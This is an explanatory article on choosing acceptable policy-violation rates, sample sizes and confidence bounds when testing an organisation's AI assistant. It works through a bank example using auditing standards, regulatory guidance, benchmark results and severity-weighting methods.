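# Setting acceptable violation rates and statistical confidence for tests of an organisation's AI policy

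## What a violation rate measures

A violation rate is the share of conversations in which an AI assistant breaks a rule that applied to them. Banks, hospitals, carmakers and public authorities now use large language models, programs that write text in reply to text, as assistants to answer their customers. Each organisation has its own rules for what the assistant may tell people, and many of these have little to do with the general ban on harmful content that model developers build in. For example, a bank may forbid investment advice, and a carmaker may forbid any mention of a rival. To find out whether the assistant follows the rules, the organisation runs it on test conversations and counts the violations. Some will nearly always turn up, so the organisation has to decide what violation rate it will accept for each rule, and how confident it must be, based on the test, that the assistant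 stays below that rate.

Suppose a bank's AI assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month. The bank's policy for it has three clauses, each a single rule written so that a judge can decide whether a response breaks it. Clause A prescribes the house style, and a breach is minor. Clause B forbids the assistant from promising a refund that is not in the bank's tariff, its published list of charges and refunds, and a breach is major. Clause C forbids the assistant from revealing another customer's data, and a breach is critical.

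### From a written clause to a count

A policy clause has to be made more precise before anyone can count violations of it. *Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) splits each clause into a trigger (when it applies), a scope (which part of the response it governs) and an effect (what it permits, requires or forbids). For Clause B, the trigger is a customer asking for a refund, the scope is whatever the assistant writes about refunds, and the effect is a ban on promises that the tariff does not cover. The trigger also determines which conversations are relevant, meaning those in which the clause applies and the assistant could break it. The count for Clause B therefore excludes a conversation in which the customer only asks when a branch opens.

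A tester then writes a test case, such as a customer asking for a 35-euro overdraft fee back "as a gesture of goodwill". The assistant responds, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, decides whether the response violates the clause. Some responses are ambiguous. For example, the assistant might write that it has passed on the request and that the customer should see the money soon. Unless the clause specifies whether this counts as a promise, two judges can arrive at different violation rates from the same responses.

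*Compass* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested models clause by clause on the policies of eight invented organisations, one each in the automotive, government, financial, healthcare, travel, telecom, education and recruiting sectors. Each organisation has an allowlist of topics its assistant should help with and a denylist of things it must not do. Together, the eight organisations have 42 allowlist and 52 denylist clauses. For every clause, a language model wrote ten plain queries, and a validating model discarded those that did not fit. Models then wrote harder "edge" queries, which were either permitted requests that look forbidden or forbidden requests disguised as, for example, a hypothetical scenario or a question about disclosure law. After validation, 5,920 queries remained, about 63 per clause.

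| Query type | Queries | Average per clause | Handled correctly (lowest to highest of seven models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted, plain | 384 | 9 | 97.5–99.8% |
| Permitted, looks forbidden | 2,177 | 52 | 79.7–96.6% |
| Forbidden, plain | 516 | 10 | 13.0–39.6% |
| Forbidden, disguised | 2,843 | 55 | 3.3–20.5% |

The abstract gives the 13–40% range for adversarial requests, but in the results that range applies to plain forbidden queries, and the models did worse on disguised ones. None of the seven models is newer than 2025, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants. Liu and colleagues tested five mostly newer models and measured error rates of 2.4% to 4.2% on queries that involved one clause at a time. The rates rose to 15.9% to 49.3% on deliberately difficult queries, where one response had to satisfy several of the same clauses together.

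Much of the high failure rate on forbidden queries also comes from how the study defined failure. Choi and colleagues counted a response to such a query as correct only if it both refused the request and complied with the policy. On the plain forbidden queries, 25.8% of responses met that standard, a failure rate of 74.2%. Yet the judge found a breach of policy in only 11.1% of responses. The other 63.1% contained no refusal and, in the judge's view, no breach. For the disguised queries, the failure rate was 90.8% and the breach rate 25.1%. The researchers interpret responses with neither a refusal nor a breach as failures to recognise forbidden requests, which may well be right for many of them. Still, an assistant that answers a question about a rival's cars by describing its own company's models has arguably complied with the clause on competitors. Clause B forbids a promise without requiring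 a refusal, so the bank should count promises.

Choi and colleagues describe scores on the disguised queries as "far from acceptable levels for deployment", but they do not say what level would be acceptable, and they give no confidence intervals. An organisation that used their method would get a rate for each kind of query but would still have to decide what rate to accept.

### The unit and the denominator

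IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of the international auditing standard on sampling, defines the sampling unit as the individual items that make up a population. For a chat assistant, the unit could be, for example, a response, a conversation or a customer, so a violation rate of 1% is ambiguous unless the unit is stated. Suppose each response in a refund conversation has a 1% chance of containing a forbidden promise, independently of the others. A conversation with five such responses contains at least one promise with probability 1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%. If the 1% is instead the chance per conversation, again independently, a customer who raises refunds in twelve conversations receives at least one forbidden promise with probability 1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%. The bank counts conversations, so a conversation with three violations of a clause counts once.

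The choice of denominator can change the rate further. Liu and colleagues report that human annotators found errors in 174 of 1,000 real exchanges from one company's deployed chatbots, or 17.4%. No policy clearly applied in 183 of the exchanges, which contained only 4 of the errors. Excluding those exchanges raises the rate to 170 out of 817, or 20.8%. The difference is modest because some policy applied to about four in five exchanges. It is much larger for a clause that seldom applies. If the bank's assistant makes 80 forbidden refund promises a month, that is 1% of the 8,000 conversations to which Clause B applies, but 0.08% of all conversations. A limit of 1% on all 100,000 conversations would allow 1,000 such promises, or one in every eight conversations to which the clause applies.

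The bank therefore sets each limit as a share of relevant conversations, with stricter limits where one violation does more harm.

| Clause | Severity | Relevant conversations a month | Limit | Violations at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the house style | minor | 100,000 | 5% | 5,000 a month |
| B: promise no refund outside the tariff | major | 8,000 | 1% | 80 a month |
| C: never reveal another customer's data | critical | 500 | 0.1% | 6 a year |

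For Clause C, a 0.1% violation rate across 500 conversations a month is six violations a year. It is useful to report this count next to the percentage, because a manager may approve "0.1%" without much thought but hesitate over six conversations a year in which a stranger sees a customer's data.

### Observed rate, true rate and limit

The limit is the highest true violation rate that the bank decides to tolerate. The true rate is the share of all relevant conversations the assistant will have in which it breaks the clause, and nobody knows it. The observed rate is the share of conversations in one test in which the assistant broke the clause. Auditors define the limit and the true rate separately. Under XRB's *ISA (NZ) 530*, the New Zealand edition of the same auditing standard, the auditor sets a "tolerable rate of deviation" and then seeks assurance that the actual rate in the population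 does not exceed it. Confusion usually starts when someone compares an observed rate of 0.5% with a limit of 1% and declares the clause safe. That comparison leaves out the true rate, which is the rate customers will experience.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy across the broader universe of similar questions. The bank could run the same 200 refund cases every night for a year and learn very precisely how the assistant does on those 200, but its customers will send others. Uncertainty about the wider population is larger because it includes the chance variation in which questions were chosen for the test. NIST points out that two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the same data show no clear difference across the wider population.

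### The binomial model

How far can the observed rate stray from the true one? The usual answer is the binomial model. If a test has n cases and each has the same chance p of ending in a violation, the probability of exactly k violations is

P(X = k) = C(n, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here pᵏ is the chance that k particular cases all end in violations, (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ is the chance that the other n − k cases are all clean, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k cases from n.

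Suppose the assistant's true violation rate for Clause B is exactly at the limit, p = 0.01, and the bank runs 100 refund cases. The probability of no violations is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 36.6%. The probability of one violation is 37.0%, of two 18.5%, and of three or more 7.9%. The observed rate could therefore be 0%, 1%, 2% or higher by chance. An assistant with a true rate of 3%, three times the limit, would still show no violations in 0.97¹⁰⁰ = 4.8% of such tests. With only 63 cases, the average per clause in the work of Choi and colleagues, that probability rises to 14.7%.

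The model assumes that the cases are independent, meaning that once the rate is known, the outcome of one case gives no information about another. Test sets often break this assumption. Choi and colleagues made six disguised variants from each plain forbidden query, and a model that falls for one variant will probably fall for the others. The 65 queries for a denylist clause therefore come from about ten original requests. Their effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry the same information, is somewhere between 10 and 65. For this reason, *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026), a stress test of judge models, treats results from the same item as a cluster when calculating error bars. Running one case many times raises the same problem, because a repeat adds little information when a model's answers are consistent. That consistency can differ between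 tasks with similar average scores. NIST compared two reasoning tasks on which the tested models averaged about 83%, and found that the models answered individual questions more consistently on one task than on the other.

The second assumption is that the violation rate is constant, but in real conversations it varies. In the exchanges that Liu and colleagues report, the error rate was 9.4% where one policy applied and 29.0% where several did. The formula still holds for the average rate over the whole mix if the tester draws relevant conversations at random and uses each once, because each draw then has that average chance of being a violation. If the tester picks the mix by hand, the result describes only that mix. If the bank changes the model or its instructions halfway through the test, the result describes neither version. AUASB, the Australian auditing standard-setter, reserves the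 term "statistical sampling" for methods that combine random selection with probability theory, so a binomial calculation on examples chosen for convenience does not qualify.

### What a confidence level means

Suppose the bank runs 100 independent refund cases and finds no violation. This would happen in 13.3% of tests if the true violation rate were 2%, and in 4.8% if it were 3%. The upper bound is the highest true rate still compatible with the result at a chosen confidence level. At 95% confidence, it is the rate at which 5% of such tests would find no violation, which here is 2.95%. Because this is well above the 1% limit, the test does not establish whether the bank meets Clause B. The same calculation gives the number of cases that would be enough to establish this.

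The 95% confidence level means that if the bank ran many tests and calculated the bound this way each time, the bound would be at or above the true rate in at least 95% of them. In the rest, the true rate would be higher than the bound, and the bank could not tell from the results which tests these were. The 95% is not the share of conversations that comply, or the probability that this assistant's true rate is below 2.95%. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about which rates were likely before the test.

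Some researchers assume a prior distribution but still call the result a confidence interval. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026), for example, reports "95% confidence intervals" that assume every accuracy from 0 to 100% is equally likely before the test. Under the same assumption, 100 refund cases with no violations give a 95% probability that the violation rate is below 2.92%, which is almost the same as the standard confidence limit. The assumption is still strange for a bank, because it means that, before the test, the assistant is as likely to break Clause B in most refund conversations as in a minority of them.

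A popular shortcut does much worse. It takes the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assuming that averages of many cases follow a bell curve (the central limit theorem, or CLT). If a test finds no violations in 100 cases, the standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, which implies certainty that the true rate is zero. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the shortcut for tests with fewer than a few hundred cases. A test with 63 cases per clause is well below that.

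Even a correctly calculated bound allows only for chance variation in which cases were sampled. IAASA calls the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion for any other reason "non-sampling risk". If the judge misses half of the refund promises, or the test customers give up more easily than real ones do, the true rate can be far above the bound, and raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% doesn't correct either problem.

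## How an organisation chooses a limit for each clause

A test can show that the assistant's true violation rate for Clause B is probably below 1%, but the bank needs other grounds for choosing 1% as the limit. No published figure fits every assistant. In its voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) rejects a single baseline for all applications and leaves each organisation to set its own. An invented fact can do much more harm in a medical chatbot than in a poetry app. IMDA describes several methods for setting a limit, and an organisation will usually need different methods for different clauses.

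### The auditors' tolerable rate

Auditors have set a similar limit, called the tolerable rate, for decades. Suppose a company requires a manager to approve every payment, and an auditor checks a sample of payments for the approval. Under *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the auditor might set the tolerable rate at 5% or less if the sample is the only evidence. If the auditor also has other evidence about the same control, such as interviews with the staff who apply it, 10% or more may be reasonable.

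In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5%, and an auditor who finds no missing approvals in 60 payments may accept the control. If the control failed 5% of the time, the probability of finding no failures in 60 payments would be 0.95⁶⁰ = 4.6%, just under the 5% to 10% risk that the PCAOB suggests an auditor might accept.

The bank can use this method, but it should not use the 5% figure. A missing approval often does no damage, because the payment may have been proper anyway, whereas a forbidden refund promise has already misled a customer by the time anyone counts it.

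PCAOB also explains why an auditor may accept some uncertainty. Checking every item takes time and money, which the auditor weighs against the damage a wrong conclusion would do. If they do not justify the uncertainty, the auditor has to check every item. That is realistic for Clause C, which applies to only about 17 conversations a day. If the bank can recognise those conversations in time, a member of staff could read the replies before they go out.

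### Figures from law and regulation

A limit is easiest to defend when a regulator has set it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives two examples, each of which ties a probability to a particular harm in a particular setting. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

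IMDA advises organisations to adopt any figure set by regulation, and gives the example that a regulation might require 95% accuracy in fraud detection. Such a figure is useful only if it measures what the clause covers. For example, an accuracy figure for all 100,000 conversations would show little about compliance with Clause B, which applies to only 8,000 of them.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them but sets no numerical limit. Article 9 (European Commission, official online text as amended to 27 July 2026) requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. Providers must also reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 15 adds that high-risk systems must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy". According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona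 Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026), accuracy here means how well the system performs its intended task, which is broader than the share of correct predictions. The researchers expect the technical standards being prepared for the Act to deal mainly with procedure and leave the acceptance threshold to each provider.

These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. An assistant that only answers customers' questions about fees is probably not high-risk, but one that assessed their credit probably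 would be. The bank can still follow Article 9 voluntarily by writing down its metric and limit before it tests.

### Comparison with staff, the base model and earlier versions

When no absolute figure exists, IMDA suggests a comparison. The most natural comparison is with the people who did the work before. Suppose reviewers at the bank read 1,000 staff replies and find that 50 break the house style. The bank then sets the limit for Clause A at 5%, so that the assistant has to be at least as consistent as the staff. This baseline is itself an estimate, because with a sample like this the 95% confidence interval for the true staff rate runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%.

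It is also unclear which humans a system should be compared with. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether the standard should be the average person or the best one, and whether a system should match people or do better. They argue that the answer depends on the system's role. A hospital that replaces dermatologists' check-ups with a skin-cancer detector should require it to outperform the dermatologists. If the detector only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. The same distinction applies to a bank assistant that answers customers directly and one that drafts replies for staff to check.

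A fair comparison also needs similar conversations. If the bank passes its most awkward refund disputes to staff, their violation rate will look worse than it would on the assistant's cases. Equal violation rates can also involve different patterns of harm. An employee who misunderstands the overdraft fee misleads the customers they serve, while an assistant with the same misunderstanding may mislead everyone who asks about it.

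The base model, the general-purpose language model on which the bank built its assistant, is another possible baseline. IMDA considers it reasonable to expect an application to be at least as safe as its base model. This is a sensible check against general harms, because a developer can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, but it is much less useful for Clause B. The base model has no information about the bank's tariff, so the assistant could easily make fewer forbidden promises than the base model and still make far too many.

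The bank can easily compare the assistant with its previous version, because it already has the test cases and the old results. European transport regulation similarly requires that a new system bring no more risk than the existing state of the art. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a baseline that moves with each release can hide a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new version breaks Clause B 10% more often than the one before, and the bank's tests are too small to detect the difference. After eight new versions, a violation rate of 1% would become 1% × 1.1⁸ ≈ 2.1%. Using a fixed limit alongside the comparison protects against this gradual increase.

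### A loss budget

For Clause B, the bank can start from money. It decides how much it is willing to lose each month to forbidden refund promises, and divides this by what it would lose if every relevant conversation contained one:

limit = loss budget / (relevant conversations × cost per violation)

limit = $4,000 / (8,000 × $50) = 0.01 = 1%

The bank can count the relevant conversations in its logs, but the cost per violation is harder to estimate. Suppose 98% of violations cost $34 each, for a small refund and some staff time, and the other 2% turn into disputes that cost $834 each. The average is 0.98 × $34 + 0.02 × $834 = $50. Disputes account for a third of that average, but there would be only one or two a month, so the bank needs a long record to estimate the average well. If 4% of violations became disputes, the average cost would be $66 and the limit would fall to 0.76%.

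The limit also depends on volume. If refund conversations doubled to 16,000 a month and the budget stayed the same, the limit would fall to 0.5%.

Even with correct inputs, the formula keeps the bank within its budget only on average. At a true rate of 1%, the assistant makes 80 forbidden promises in an average month, but the number varies by chance and exceeds 80 in nearly half the months. If every violation costs exactly $50, the bank needs a true rate of about 0.83% or lower to stay within $4,000 in 95% of months.

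A more serious problem is that a loss budget normally counts only the organisation's own losses. A customer who receives a false promise, gets no refund and gives up costs the bank nothing. If half of the misled customers did this, the average cost per violation would drop from $50 to $25, and the formula would loosen the limit to a 2% violation rate because customers were bearing more of the losses themselves. To avoid this, the bank should count what each false promise costs the customer, whether or not the customer complains.

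Some harms have no sensible price. Ziosi and colleagues describe cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to safety-critical decisions under high uncertainty, partly because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can quantify. To use it for Clause C, the bank would have to put a price on showing one customer's account to another. The bank can instead decide how many disclosures to tolerate, and the 0.1% limit follows from its decision to tolerate at most six a year. The arithmetic does not justify that number, so a named manager has to approve it.

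### A pilot test

When a use is new and there is nothing to compare it with, IMDA suggests running a quick pilot test on part of the dataset and basing the threshold on the results. A pilot can show whether a limit is achievable and whether judges agree on what the clause forbids, but it is a poor basis for the limit itself because it measures how the assistant behaves now. If the pilot shows a violation rate of 4% and the bank adopts that as its limit, the bank has merely approved the assistant's current behaviour.

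Small pilots are also imprecise. One violation in 50 cases is an observed rate of 2%, but the upper bound on the true rate at 95% confidence is 9.1%. A bank that uses a pilot should keep those cases out of the main test and fix the limit before the main test starts. Otherwise it tunes the limit to the same cases it uses to judge the assistant.

### Hard gates and zero tolerance

IMDA recommends what it calls hard gates for severe or irreversible harm, where even rare failures are unacceptable. Its examples include terrorist content, sexual material involving children, and high-stakes topics such as self-harm. The benchmark threshold is zero failures, and the developer has to fix any failure and retest until none remain. The bank sets a hard gate for Clause C, so a single disclosure of another customer's data in a test blocks release until someone has investigated and fixed the cause.

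"Zero tolerance" describes how the bank responds to a violation it has seen, and cannot guarantee that the true rate is zero. IMDA acknowledges that a pass indicates the developer has dealt with the known cases in the benchmark, but that the application may still produce prohibited content in edge cases because the underlying model is probabilistic. If the assistant's true violation rate for Clause C were exactly 0.1%, it would still have a 60.6% chance (0.999⁵⁰⁰) of completing 500 independent test cases without a violation. The bank therefore still needs the 0.1% limit and a test large enough to check it.

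A hard gate also gives teams an incentive to test less. An assistant with a true violation rate of 0.02%, a fifth of the limit, has a 45.1% chance (1 − 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰) of producing at least one violation in 3,000 test cases, which would fail it. In 100 cases, the chance is only 2%. A team in a hurry could therefore pass by running fewer cases, unless the bank fixes the minimum number in advance.

Some of the violations that stop a release will be false alarms. IMDA notes that a faulty judge model sometimes causes a bad test result, so it makes sense to investigate before changing the assistant. False alarms are also a reason to have few hard gates. If the bank made Clause A a hard gate, a single misplaced greeting could delay a release.

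### Fixing the limit before the test

IMDA advises organisations to set thresholds before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. It allows an organisation to tighten a threshold afterwards if the failures turn out to be more harmful than expected, or to relax one if the failures have little impact or other safeguards contain them. The organisation must base any change on evidence and document it, and must not quietly change a threshold to get a pass.

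Suppose a test suggests that the assistant breaks Clause B in 2% of refund conversations. Raising the limit from 1% to 2% because the launch date is near would be the kind of change the authority warns against. But if the bank added a filter that blocked half of the forbidden promises, customers would receive them in about 1% of refund conversations, and the bank could argue for a limit of 2% on the unfiltered assistant. It would be simpler to keep the limit at 1% and test the assistant together with the filter, since customers only see what comes through it.

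The bank can still reject a pass under the rule against quiet changes. IMDA points out that an application can pass with 99% accuracy while the remaining 1% of its answers are dangerous. PCAOB similarly requires auditors to consider the nature and cause of deviations as well as their number, for example whether a missing approval was a mistake or deliberate. For Clause B, someone at the bank should read each forbidden promise in the test, because a promise to refund a mortgage fee can do far more harm than one to refund a card fee.

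An organisation can combine a pass mark with hard gates, as in Litmus, a service that GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, built so that other agencies could test their chatbots. According to IMDA, Litmus has 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing responses, in categories such as security, specialised advice and political content. The default pass mark is 95% safe responses, so a chatbot could give 80 unsafe responses on the full set and still pass. Agencies can adjust this threshold. Whatever the overall score, a single response that gives harmful specialised advice or could mislead citizens requires investigation and a remedy.

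The default is based on the view that most users are harmless, that a chatbot should resist casual and moderately skilled attacks, and that no chatbot can resist every inventive one. This explains why the threshold is below 100%, but it would justify 90% or 98% as well as 95%. An agency that adopts the default should also check how the failures are distributed across categories. If one category contained 400 prompts and all 80 unsafe responses were in it, the chatbot would fail 20% of the prompts in that category and still pass overall. The 5% is only an observed rate on deliberately provocative prompts, so it does not predict how often ordinary citizens will receive an unsafe response.

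### Who should decide

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that an acceptance threshold is a normative choice as well as a technical one, because it sets how much harm is tolerable when an organisation deploys a system. This remains true when a loss budget derives the limit from a formula, because someone still has to choose the $4,000 and decide whether the $50 includes the customer's losses. The researchers develop their argument for a skin-cancer detector, but it does not rely on anything specific to medicine.

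The bank also needs a limit on how often the assistant refuses requests that the policy permits. An assistant that refused to discuss refunds at all would never break Clause B, but it would be useless in 8,000 conversations a month. If the bank limited only violations, it would in effect be deciding that unhelpful refusals do not matter.

If the limit is partly a judgement about harm, the testing team should not set it alone. The team can work out how many test cases a given limit requires and report what the assistant achieves, but it may be under pressure to get the assistant released, and it does not answer to the customers. The PCAOB auditing standard separates these roles by having the auditor, not the department that operates the control, determine the tolerable rate. At the bank, the manager responsible for the consequences of a violation should set the limit, and the compliance department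 should be able to reject one it considers too loose. For harms that reach well beyond an organisation's own customers, Ziosi and colleagues cite proposals to involve the public, for example through panels of affected groups.

| Clause | Basis for the limit | Limit | Who decides | When to reconsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 breaches in 1,000 staff replies | 5% | head of customer communications | the house style changes |
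| B | loss budget of $4,000 a month | 1% | head of retail banking | the tariff, the volume or the cost per violation changes |
| C | at most 6 disclosures a year, plus a hard gate | 0.1% | executive responsible for customer data | any disclosure, in a test or in use |

The bank should record the calculation behind each limit, who approved it and when. Otherwise, a later manager who finds "1%" in the policy can't tell whether that limit still makes sense after the volume has doubled.

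### Does a tolerated rate license harm?

A written limit of 1% for Clause B means a manager has accepted up to 80 forbidden promises a month. A critic could see this as permission to mislead 80 customers. The usual reply is that not setting a limit doesn't make the assistant safer. A bank that releases an assistant without a limit accepts whatever violation rate the assistant has, and may not know what that rate is. Putting the limit in writing also lets other people challenge it.

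This reply is convincing, but it doesn't address the risk that the bank will treat the limit as a target. Suppose the current assistant breaks Clause B in 0.3% of refund conversations, and a cheaper model would do so in 0.9%. Both rates are below the limit, so the bank could switch to the cheaper model, triple the number of misled customers and still comply with its policy.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a principle from safety regulation that organisations should reduce risks to a level "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, the bank would not release the assistant if its violation rate were above 1%, and would still have to make any improvement worth its cost if the rate were lower. It would then need a separate justification for moving to the cheaper model. The AI Act takes a similar approach. The European Commission's *Article 9* text requires providers of high-risk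 systems to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. For Clause C, the bank could give the assistant access only to the logged-in customer's records, which would probably prevent more disclosures than any choice of limit.

### The customer who was misled

A low violation rate does not help the customer who receives a false promise, and it may not be a defence against that customer's claim. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. But the airline's policy, on a page the answer linked to, excluded applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets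 and applied for the reduction, but the airline refused it.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also found that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

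The legal question was whether the airline had taken reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate. The decision does not mention how often the chatbot was wrong, and Air Canada provided no information about the nature of the system. The decision therefore leaves open whether good test results would have helped. They might have, since a company that sets limits in advance, tests against them and fixes what it finds has some evidence of care. But the same documents would also show that the company expected some customers to receive false information. Courts elsewhere do not have to follow a small-claims decision from one Canadian province, so it is weak evidence of how they would treat either argument.

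The bank should therefore use the 1% limit only to decide whether to release the assistant, not to decide what it owes a particular customer. When a customer shows that the assistant promised a refund outside the tariff, the bank should be prepared to pay it even if the assistant passed every test, and it should include these payments in the $50 figure it used to calculate the limit.

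## Combining severity with frequency

Even with a limit for each clause, the bank has to compare different kinds of harm to reach a single verdict on the assistant. Suppose a breach of the house style (Clause A) costs $1 on average, a forbidden refund promise (Clause B) $50, and a disclosure of another customer's data (Clause C) $20,000. The last figure covers investigation, notification and compensation, but excludes any harm that has no price.

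| Clause | Violations a month at the limit | Cost per violation | Expected monthly loss at the limits | Expected monthly loss with C at ten times its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5,000 | $1 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| B | 80 | $50 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| C | 0.5 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | 5,080.5 | | $19,000 | $109,000 |

If Clause C were violated at ten times its limit, there would be five disclosures a month and the expected loss would rise by $90,000. The simplest summary of the results is the pooled unweighted rate, which divides all violations by all the occasions on which a clause applied. It would rise only from 5,080.5 / 108,500 = 4.682% to 5,085 / 108,500 = 4.687%, or by about 0.004 percentage points. Nobody would notice 4.5 extra violations in the total, because the monthly number of style breaches varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 69.

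### Severity in AI safety benchmarks

Many published tests of AI safety leave severity out. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Of these, 166 (79%) rely solely or mainly on a binary proportion, such as the share of responses that are harmful. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example with earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 rely on the benchmark authors' judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason. One researcher coded the benchmarks and another checked the coding, and the team describes the counts as indicative.

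The review's main criticism of severity scales is that their numbers often have no stated meaning. A scale from 1 to 5 ranks harms, but a reader can't tell whether the step from 1 to 2 adds as much harm as the step from 4 to 5. Yu and colleagues recommend that benchmark designers say whether the steps are equal, grow by multiples, or mark a threshold beyond which harm is catastrophic.

A binary count is acceptable in itself. The bank also records only whether a response breaks a clause, and it accounts for severity through the different limits. Binary counts become a problem when someone pools them across unlike harms. Yu and colleagues give the example of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests whose designers report one attack success rate across very different categories.

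### From a test rate to a frequency in use

To estimate harm, the bank needs to know how often violations reach customers, which depends on how often each clause applies. Yu and colleagues propose a "calibrated frequency" for this purpose:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

Prevalence is the share of real queries that fall into a category. The researchers took refusal rates from AIR 2024, a benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. In WildChat, 5.93% of queries concerned sexual content and 0.79% concerned violence or extremism.

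| Model | Category | Refusal rate | Calibrated frequency | Per 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | sexual content | 82.6% | 0.174 × 0.0593 = 0.01032 | 103 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | violence or extremism | 84.7% | 0.153 × 0.0079 = 0.00121 | 12 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | sexual content | 65.3% | 0.347 × 0.0593 = 0.02058 | 206 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | violence or extremism | 68.2% | 0.318 × 0.0079 = 0.00251 | 25 |

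Claude 3 Sonnet refused the two kinds of request about equally often, but the estimated frequency of unrefused requests is more than eight times higher for sexual content. Both models date from 2024, so the rows are useful only to illustrate the arithmetic.

The estimates are rough because they combine a failure rate on benchmark prompts with the prevalence of ordinary queries, and a model may respond quite differently to ordinary queries than to benchmark prompts. AIR 2024 has a separate score for ambiguous responses, but the formula counts them as failures because they are not refusals. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample and claim only that prevalence can change the overall assessment.

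The bank can do better because it can use its own logs to count how often each clause applies, but this measures only frequency. Eight times as many responses about sex as about extremism do not necessarily cause eight times the harm. The four methods below differ in how they account for severity.

### Separate limits for each severity class

Factory inspectors have long sorted defects into critical, major and minor. In a batch of kettles, a live wire touching the casing would be critical, a dead switch major and a scratch minor. Each class has its own limit, and the batch has to meet all of them:

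pass only if pᵢ ≤ Lᵢ for every class i

Here pᵢ is the violation rate and Lᵢ is the limit. The bank's three limits follow this pattern, with one clause in each class. To use this method, the bank only has to rank harms by severity, without deciding how many misplaced greetings are as bad as one disclosure.

Because the method never adds up harms across clauses, it can reject the less harmful of two assistants. An assistant that breaks the house style in 5.2% of conversations and never breaks the other clauses would fail with an expected loss of $5,200 a month, while one exactly at all three limits would pass with an expected loss of $19,000. The total permitted loss can also grow unnoticed as the policy gets longer. If the bank added nine more major clauses with the same volume, cost and limit as Clause B, the permitted loss from major violations would rise from $4,000 to $40,000 a month.

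If a class contains several clauses, each clause needs its own limit. Under a shared limit, the class can pass even when the assistant often violates one clause, because it rarely violates another. An overall pass mark can hide failures in one category in the same way.

The classes also have to separate serious violations from less serious ones. Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues (2026), in *SOCpilot*, tested whether language models' plans for responding to cyberattacks complied with a security team's policy. The policy labelled every active rule "hard", so the share of plans with a hard violation was the same as the share with any violation. Yet the violations differed, with models proposing to restore a computer without approval in 431 cases and to isolate one in 35. The bank could easily end up with every clause in the top class if each department graded its own, since few managers will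 call their own rule minor. A written criterion would help, for example that a violation is critical only if it causes a person serious harm that the bank cannot reverse.

### The likelihood-severity matrix

Many organisations place each risk in a grid with frequency on one side and severity on the other. A common version numbers the levels and multiplies them:

score = frequency level × severity level

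Suppose the bank assigns frequency level 1 to fewer than 10 violations a month, level 2 to 10–999 and level 3 to 1,000 or more. It also assigns severity level 1 to minor violations, level 2 to major ones and level 3 to critical ones.

| Clause | Violations a month | Frequency level | Severity level | Score | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at its limit | 5,000 | 3 | 1 | 3 | $5,000 |
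| B at its limit | 80 | 2 | 2 | 4 | $4,000 |
| C at its limit | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | $10,000 |
| C at ten times its limit | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 | $100,000 |

Clause B has the highest score but the lowest expected loss. Clause C's score stays at 3 when disclosures increase tenfold, because both frequencies fall into the lowest band. It would still be 3 with nine disclosures a month, at an expected cost of $180,000.

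The risk analyst Tony Cox described these faults in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). A matrix can give the same rating to very different risks, and can rate the smaller of two risks higher. Cox warned that using a matrix can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones frequent. The bank's clauses follow that pattern, and so will those of many other organisations.

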